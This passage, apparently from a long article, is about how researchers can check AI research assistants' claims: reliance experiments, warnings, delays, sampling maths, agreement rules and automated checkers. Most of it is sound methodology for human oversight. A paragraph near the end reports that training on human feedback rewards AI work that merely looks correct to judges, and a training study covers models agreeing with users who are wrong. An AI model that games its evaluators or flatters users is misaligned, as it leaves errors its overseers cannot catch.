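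Software could highlight contradictions, as Kim and colleagues suggest. In a literature review, it could compare the numbers in the text with those in the extraction table. It would not catch errors that the assistant repeats consistently.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

AI products often carry a standing warning that the output may be wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a warning with two more elaborate aids. They asked 400 online participants to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

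One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third group saw it with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed wrong advice | Ignored right advice |
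|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a warning | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 points, but under-reliance seems to have risen by almost as much. Leaving the answer unstated reduced over-reliance by a similar amount, with a smaller apparent rise in under-reliance. Chance could explain both rises, but they are too large to ignore.

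Surprisingly, only the warning, the simplest aid, reduced both kinds of mistake. Bo and colleagues report that it significantly improved the ratio of how often people followed right advice to how often they followed wrong advice (p = 0.04). But they tested this ratio 12 times, once for each of the three aids on the logic questions and three times for each aid on the jar questions, using different definitions of reliance. One result of this size among 12 could easily be luck, and the warning did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions. Bo and colleagues also expect people who see the same warning every day to learn to ignore it, as scientists who use a research assistant for months might.

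Highlighting may have confused people because a low word probability does not always mean a doubtful fact. A model may give "large" a low probability because "big" would fit just as well, yet give a wrong number a high probability. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the plain advice did.

Other ways of stating uncertainty have had mixed results. Irons and colleagues cite a study in which first-person hedges in the AI's answers reduced trust and made users more accurate. In an experiment on choosing food, described below, stating the AI's confidence as a percentage made no detectable difference. Such statements can help people spot errors if they match the model's real confidence, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation.

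People's confidence was a poor sign of whether they were right. On the logic questions, participants in Bo and colleagues' study gained more confidence after wrongly following or ignoring the advice than after making the right choice.

### Making people think before they see the answer

If people accept answers because checking takes effort, a system can require some of that effort before it shows the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 online participants. They saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace.

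In one design, people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in a third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, one of which also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time in the three delayed designs. Their accuracy in these cases was 8% when they saw the suggestion at once and 27% in the delayed designs, still below the 49% accuracy of people who answered the same questions with no AI.

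Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the delayed designs and 56% without them. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the experiment as showing less reliance on correct suggestions. Delaying the answer therefore reduced over-reliance but caused some under-reliance.

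These figures combine all three delayed designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the result is weak evidence for answering first in particular. Bo and colleagues' experiment also raises doubt, because people who saw plain advice followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answer, even though everyone had answered first.

More friction can also make people ignore good advice. For some of the jar questions, Bo and colleagues removed the last step of GPT-4o's calculation, so participants had to do the sum themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. Some people probably decided the sum was not worth doing.

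Participants also found the delayed designs more complex. In general, they did worst on the AI's wrong suggestions when using the designs they liked and trusted most, so a company that chooses a design based on users' preferences may choose one that leads them to miss more errors.

For scientists, answering first can mean extracting a number from the paper before seeing the AI's version. That provides an independent check but loses most of the time the tool was meant to save. Still, scientists might benefit more than the participants did, because on the full task the delayed designs helped mainly people who enjoy demanding thinking, as many scientists presumably do.

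### Training and feedback

Little of the evidence on training people to use AI well is encouraging. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. Sixty participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did both before and after a lesson on writing prompts. Some participants' lesson focused on this tendency. After the lesson, the assistant repeated fewer of the participants' mistaken rankings and gave better advice. But errors from the participants' own rankings still spread through the conversation, and the researchers conclude that training alone may not be enough.

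In a think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues had participants answer three questions with ChatGPT, then showed them follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong, and had them try the same questions again. Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. The study is small, but it suggests that questioning a model can make people more confident without correcting their errors. In medicine, according to Buçinca and colleagues, prompts to think at the moment of decision have improved diagnoses more than courses on reasoning errors have.

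Feedback has clearer effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI or another adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the fifth conversation tested how much they still relied on the AI.

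Across the experiments, people who received feedback followed a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time, compared with 38% and 48% for people who received no feedback. People who weren't told the answers therefore learned nothing about the AI's reliability from five conversations of up to five minutes each. Trust usually started high and fell when people saw errors, so feedback mainly lowered trust in bad advisers.

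People learn from this kind of feedback how often a tool is right, but not which of its answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that people resisted false claims better than true ones, except when they were already very confident in their own answer. If an assistant is usually right, telling people about a few of its errors might therefore make them reject more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Specialists may do better, because they more often have good reason to be confident.

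### Trials with researchers

In many of these experiments, participants received questions they could not easily answer, a fixed piece of advice and little reward for being right. A scientist knows more about the subject and has a reputation to lose, but also has far more to check than a participant answering eight quiz questions. Expertise should make sources easier to use, but it will not help much if the scientist has no time to open them.

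Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an aid called PaperTrail with 26 researchers. PaperTrail splits an AI's answer and its source papers into individual claims and pieces of evidence, then matches them. Unlike an ordinary citation, it marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

Each researcher asked an AI about papers and then edited a text the AI had written, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of editing under time pressure, and participants' comments suggest the extra information cluttered the screen. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, since PaperTrail may have made unsupported claims easier to see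 but not quick enough to deal with.

The trial measured reliance by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the AI's text into the researcher's version, adjusted for length. This shows how much people rewrote but not whether they fixed the errors. Deleting the made-up "27%" from the summary of Illingworth's poetry study would barely change the score, while polishing the style of a correct paragraph would change it a lot. With PaperTrail, the researchers may therefore have corrected more errors, or rejected more correct claims, without the measure detecting it.

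## How much to check, and which claims

A scientist rarely has time to check everything an AI research assistant writes. Huang and colleagues found that checking a single claim can take hours. But if she knows roughly how often the assistant is wrong and how many of its errors her checks catch, she can estimate how many will remain and decide where to spend her time.

### What a full check leaves behind

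Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong and *d* the detection rate. If the scientist checks every claim and corrects every error she notices, the share still wrong is

*e*(1 − *d*).

Suppose that a report has 200 claims and 10% of them, or 20, are wrong. People in the CSIRO experiment detected 81% of wrong claims when they had three passages from the article. At that rate, about 4 errors would remain in the report. With an AI explanation, they detected 41%, which would leave about 12.

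If she checks only a share *c* of the claims, chosen at random, the remaining error is *e*(1 − *cd*). Checking a quarter of them with a detection rate of 81% would lower the error from 10% to 8%. So a small random check does little to improve a report, though it can show how good the report is.

Ten per cent is a plausible starting estimate of the error rate for cited claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations of real papers. One language model judged that 15.9% of the citations did not support the claim, and another judged that 10.6% did not. Both read only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected some claims that the full paper supports. Human authors do no better. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a review of 15 studies that put the rate of such errors in published papers at 14.5%.

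The detection rate depends on the kind of error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. A scientist who mainly worries about subtle overclaims should probably assume a lower detection rate than one who worries about wrong drugs or reversed results.

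Checks also produce false alarms. People who had the three passages rejected 16% of the right answers. If 10 of every 100 claims are wrong, these people would reject about 8 wrong claims and 14 right ones. As assistants improve, checkers will spend more of their time on claims that are right.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

The CSIRO detection rates come from an experiment in which about 30% of the answers were wrong. They may not hold for a report in which 10% are wrong, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage.

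*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped mammograms from 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload, bringing the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each added case, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the higher cancer rate may not explain all of the improvement. But the researchers could not have made half of a real clinic's cases cancerous without the staff noticing.

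The misses could arise because people become worse at recognising a target or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not detectably change.

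The standard model gives an estimate of how much such a shift could matter for checking claims. In this model, each claim causes the checker some amount of doubt, and she rejects the claim when her doubt passes a threshold. The amount of doubt follows one bell curve for right claims and another, with a higher average, for wrong claims. If she catches 81% of wrong claims and rejects 16% of right ones, the averages of the two curves are 1.87 standard deviations apart.

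The threshold that gives the fewest total mistakes rises as wrong claims become rarer. When the share of wrong claims falls from 30% to 10%, the threshold rises by 0.72 standard deviations. This is ln(9 ÷ 2.33)/1.87, where 2.33 and 9 are the numbers of right claims per wrong one at 30% and 10%. The table shows the results for a report where 10% of the claims are wrong.

| | Same threshold as before | Threshold raised by 0.72 |
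|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 81% | 56% |
| Right claims rejected | 16% | 4% |
| Errors left per 100 claims | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Mistakes of both kinds per 100 claims | 16.3 | 8.3 |

If the checker raised her threshold, she would make about half as many mistakes overall but leave more than twice as many errors in the report. Evans and colleagues similarly think that the low-prevalence effect is sensible in most of life but may do harm in medical screening, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

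It is uncertain how far any of this applies to reading. Caruso and colleagues found few studies in which targets made up more than 10% of cases, the range that matters most here. The shift was also larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, which scientists seldom do. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance.

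Unusual kinds of error may be harder to catch than the average detection rate suggests. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found very poor detection of the rarest items. A checker who has seen many wrong numbers but no swapped references may therefore overlook the one swapped reference in a report.

### Planting errors to find errors

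Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they have not looked at. Planting extra targets seems to work better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the real trials without raising more false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and mostly improved at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often.

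A research team could do something similar by having a colleague alter some of the claims before the check. This would also measure the checker's detection rate, as the hidden claims did in Huang and colleagues' study. If the checker caught 14 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate would be about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. The planted errors should resemble those the team expects, since changed numbers may do little to help her notice overclaims. Someone also has to list the alterations and undo them all afterwards.

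### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the scientist checks 50 of a report's 200 claims, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the report contains *k* errors, the chance that her sample includes none of them is about 0.75^*k*, or slightly less because she never checks the same claim twice. For 10 errors the exact chance is 5.2%, and for 11 it is 3.8%. At the 95% level, she can therefore rule out 11 or more errors, but the 150 unchecked claims could still contain 10.

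This assumes she would notice any error in the sample. If she detects only 70% of errors, the report could contain 15, some of them in the claims she has just approved. Even if she detected every error in the sample, finding one among the 50 would mean the whole report could contain 16.

If a check of *n* claims from a long report finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the fraction of errors that checking detects. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by language models, gives exact upper limits for perfect detection. The rate could be up to 4.6% when no cases are found in 64, and up to 0.6% when none are found in 512.

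Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, describes a course at Lehigh University in the United States that teaches students to decide how much to check based on the tool. They should check every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory. For data that a tool such as Elicit extracts directly from papers, Gogovi considers checking 25% sufficient for most research purposes, with the sample spread across different kinds of data.

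The principle is sound, but checking a fixed percentage gives very different assurance depending on the size of the table. The limits below apply to a simple random sample of 25% in which the checker finds no errors.

| Values in the table | Values checked | Possible errors, perfect detection | Possible errors, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9 (23%) | 13 (33%) |
| 200 | 50 | 10 (5%) | 15 (8%) |
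| 1,000 | 250 | 10 (1%) | 15 (1.5%) |

If a scientist checks 25% of the values in a table and finds no errors, the table could still contain about ten, whatever its size, or about 15 if she misses some errors in the values she checks. That many may be acceptable in a table of 1,000 values but not in one of 40, where she might as well check everything. She should choose how many values to check based on the error rate she can tolerate, and 25% will be too few for many small reviews.

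Spreading the sample across columns helps find a column that the tool handles badly, such as treatment effects, but each column then gets few checks. In a table with ten columns of 20 values, a 25% sample includes five values from each column. Those five checks will almost certainly find an error if half of the column is wrong, but if only four of the 20 values are wrong, they will miss all four 28% of the time.

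The arithmetic applies only if the scientist picks claims at random. Checking the claims that look suspicious will probably catch more errors, but the scientist will learn little about how many remain in the rest. Checking the first 50 is worse, since an assistant may be more accurate on the simple facts at the start of a table than on the results at the end.

### Errors that no sample of claims contains

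Checking a sample of the assistant's claims cannot reveal a study it missed, because the sample contains only what the assistant wrote. Elicit reports that its screening keeps 97% of relevant papers at the abstract stage and 99.5% at the full-text stage. If both figures hold for a review with 60 relevant papers, screening will remove about two of them. The finished report could then omit the largest trial in the field even if every statement in it is correct.

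Sampling the excluded papers is possible but inefficient. Suppose the search found 2,000 abstracts, 60 of them relevant, and Elicit excluded 93% of the irrelevant ones, as it reports. The scientist would then have about 1,800 excluded abstracts, about two of them relevant, and a random sample of 100 would have only a 10% chance of including a relevant one.

A better test is to list papers the review should include before looking at the assistant's selection, and then check which ones it missed. The list can come from earlier reviews and colleagues' suggestions. If two of 20 listed papers are missing, the assistant has probably missed at least 10% of the relevant literature, because people tend to list well-known papers, which are also easier for software to find.

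Missing values in a table were the most common mistake in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. They are easier to sample if the scientist includes blank cells. Checking a blank cell usually takes longer than checking a filled one, because there is no quote to start from.

### When two answers agree

Agreement between two extractors can show which claims need less checking. Hilkenmeier and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer*, using 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit got 81.4% of them right and the human reviewers got 86.7%. Whenever Elicit and the reviewers extracted the same information, it was correct.

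Elicit was right on about 490 data points and the humans on about 522, so both were right on between 410 and 490. Accepting every answer they shared would therefore settle 68% to 81% of the data, and someone would have to look up the rest. There were at least 410 shared answers and none was wrong, so the error rate for shared answers should be below about 0.7%.

That conclusion depends on how the team set the reference standard, which Hilkenmeier and colleagues call a "consensus-based ground truth". If a team reaches consensus by discussing only the points on which two extractors differ, it counts every shared answer as correct. Those answers would then score 100% accuracy even if some were wrong. The result is strong evidence only if someone also checked the shared answers against the papers.

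Even if the result is sound, it may not apply to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. If both extractors were as accurate on such questions as they were in this study, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2.5% of the questions and both right on 70.6%, so about 3.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

Errors that depend on each other are a bigger threat. If the human reviewer looks at Elicit's table first, and half of the reviewer's mistakes are copied from it, about 8% of the shared answers would be wrong at the same accuracies. The human answers are therefore useful only if they come from someone who has not seen the AI's. Two people reading separately can also make the same mistake, as Courvoisier and colleagues found with clinical trial abstracts.

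*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect shared errors between models and people. It is about AI safety research, but its argument applies more generally. A model that learns from people's flawed judgements will repeat their flaws, and reviewers with the same blind spots will not notice. Training on human feedback also rewards work that looks correct to human judges. The paper also warns that AI systems may make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones and are hard for a reviewer to spot. These are less of a problem for the agreement rule, because a person who extracts the data separately is unlikely to make the same mistake.

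### Software as a first filter

Software can check every claim in a report, so it could help a scientist decide which ones to read closely. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), an early example from Elicit, split a summary into claims, had a language model estimate the probability that the source supported each one, and multiplied these probabilities to score the summary. With GPT-4, it correctly judged 76.2% of summaries in a test where each document had two summaries, one with a subtle error. Checking claims separately seemed to help, since ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it did so and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one response.

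George and Stuhlmüller also inspected about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific papers. They agreed with every verdict that a claim was supported, but with only 66% of the verdicts that a claim was unsupported. This is a good pattern for a filter, because false alarms take time to check but misses leave errors in the report. However, since they inspected at most 100 accepted claims, the true error rate among such claims could still be 3% or more.

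Newer programs do more of the checking but still miss many errors. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that compares a paper's claims with the literature and runs the paper's code. The system found 76.4% of the issues in its test, and 82.1% of those that affected core claims. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that takes a whole manuscript, retrieves the freely available cited papers and checks whether they support the text. Its verdicts were right 71% of the time on eight manuscripts.

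Finding errors in the research itself is harder than checking citations. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors that undermined the main claims of machine learning papers. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. Newer models may well do better.

Automatic checkers are weakest on many of the errors that matter most in summaries. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, citing sentences, each paired with a passage from the cited paper. The models had to decide whether the citation was correct and, if not, choose one of nine kinds of error. All eight did worst on errors of meaning, such as stating a finding about one group as if it were general. Reasoning before answering improved their scores for naming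 the error by 13 points on average, but improved their scores for telling correct citations from incorrect ones by only 1.4. Liu and colleagues also supplied the relevant passage, which a checker normally has to find.

Checkers can also be too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts on cited claims with those of experts. The model and the experts agreed on 69% of the claims. The model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all claims.

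Different checkers can also give very different results for the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two of them to 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on Reddit. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. A scientist could start with the claims that both flag, but if she checked only those, she would skip more than two thirds of the flagged claims.

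Agreement between checkers that a claim is fine may be more useful. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a program that tries to trace numbers in AI-written papers back to the evidence, and a language model doing the same job. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases (95% confidence interval 90% to nearly 100%). However, on its strict setting, the program certified only 23% of the numbers. The paper warns that failing to verify a number is not evidence that it is false, so a person still has to check most of the numbers.

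A program that only confirms that a quote appears in the source is much more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the quote supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models attached exact quotes to clinical claims. Another language model judged that the quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims that had them, depending on which model was tested. Quotes rarely contradicted a claim or gave it no support, so most of the remaining claims were partly supported.

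### What a filter saves

Suppose a checker flags 75% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. In a report with 200 claims, 20 of them wrong, it would flag 15 wrong claims and 18 right ones. A scientist who catches 81% of the wrong claims she checks would find 12 errors among these 33 claims, leaving 8 in the report. If she checked all 200 claims, she would leave 4. At the CSIRO participants' pace of 33 seconds per claim, checking the flagged claims would take 18 minutes and checking all 200 would take 110.

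The filter should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, because nearly half of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with a tenth of the claims in the whole report. The risk is that she treats the other 167 claims as verified, although five of them are wrong, probably in subtle ways.

Showing the flags only after a person has read the text may help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had people search mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. They missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after they had searched than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few did. A filter would save little time if people read everything first, so this order makes most sense for the few claims on which a paper's conclusion depends.

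### Ranking claims by what a check is worth

Some errors would change a review's conclusion, while others would embarrass nobody. A scientist with limited time can rank claims by

*pDL*/*t*,

the time a check can be expected to save, as calculated earlier, divided by the time it takes. Here *L* includes other people's lost work as well as her own, and a check is worth making when the score is above 1. The values below are invented to show how the ranking works.

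| Claim | Chance of an error (*p*) | Chance of catching it (*D*) | Minutes lost to an error (*L*) | Minutes to check (*t*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size used in a meta-analysis | 10% | 80% | 600 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Causal claim in the abstract | 20% | 60% | 600 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Existence of a reference, checked by software | 1% | 95% | 60 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| Sample size in a descriptive table | 3% | 90% | 30 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
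| Background remark in the introduction | 10% | 70% | 10 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Overall conclusion drawn from 20 papers | 30% | 40% | 1,000 | 600 | 0.2 |

To estimate *L*, the scientist can ask whether her conclusion would change if the claim were wrong. The kind of claim is a good guide to *p*, since assistants make more mistakes when they combine sources than when they copy a single fact. She should raise her estimate of *p* if repeated runs give different answers or a checker flags the claim.

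The time *t* depends partly on what the tool's developer provides. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Without these, checking a result may mean redoing the analysis.

Li and colleagues propose a simpler version of such a ranking for medical meta-analyses. They sort data into three tiers by how complex it is and how much harm an error would do. Software can extract the data in the first tier alone, a person should review the data in the second, and the third still requires human judgement. Tiers are easier to apply than a formula, but they do not account for how long each check takes.

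The overall conclusion scores low in the table because checking it takes ten hours and often fails, even though an error in it would do the most harm. A low score doesn't justify accepting the conclusion unchecked. The scientist can leave it out and write her own from the data she has verified, or break it into smaller claims, such as which two trials carry the most weight, and check those. If the review will inform a clinical guideline, *L* could be ten times as large, which would raise the score to 2 and make the check worth the ten hours.

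All these scores depend on guesses, especially about *p*, so she should save some time to check a random sample of the claims she would otherwise skip. If she checks 30 of them and finds no errors, up to about 10% of the skipped claims could still be wrong, or 14% if she detects only 70% of errors. If she finds errors, her estimate of *p* for that kind of claim was probably too low, and other claims of that kind should move up the list.
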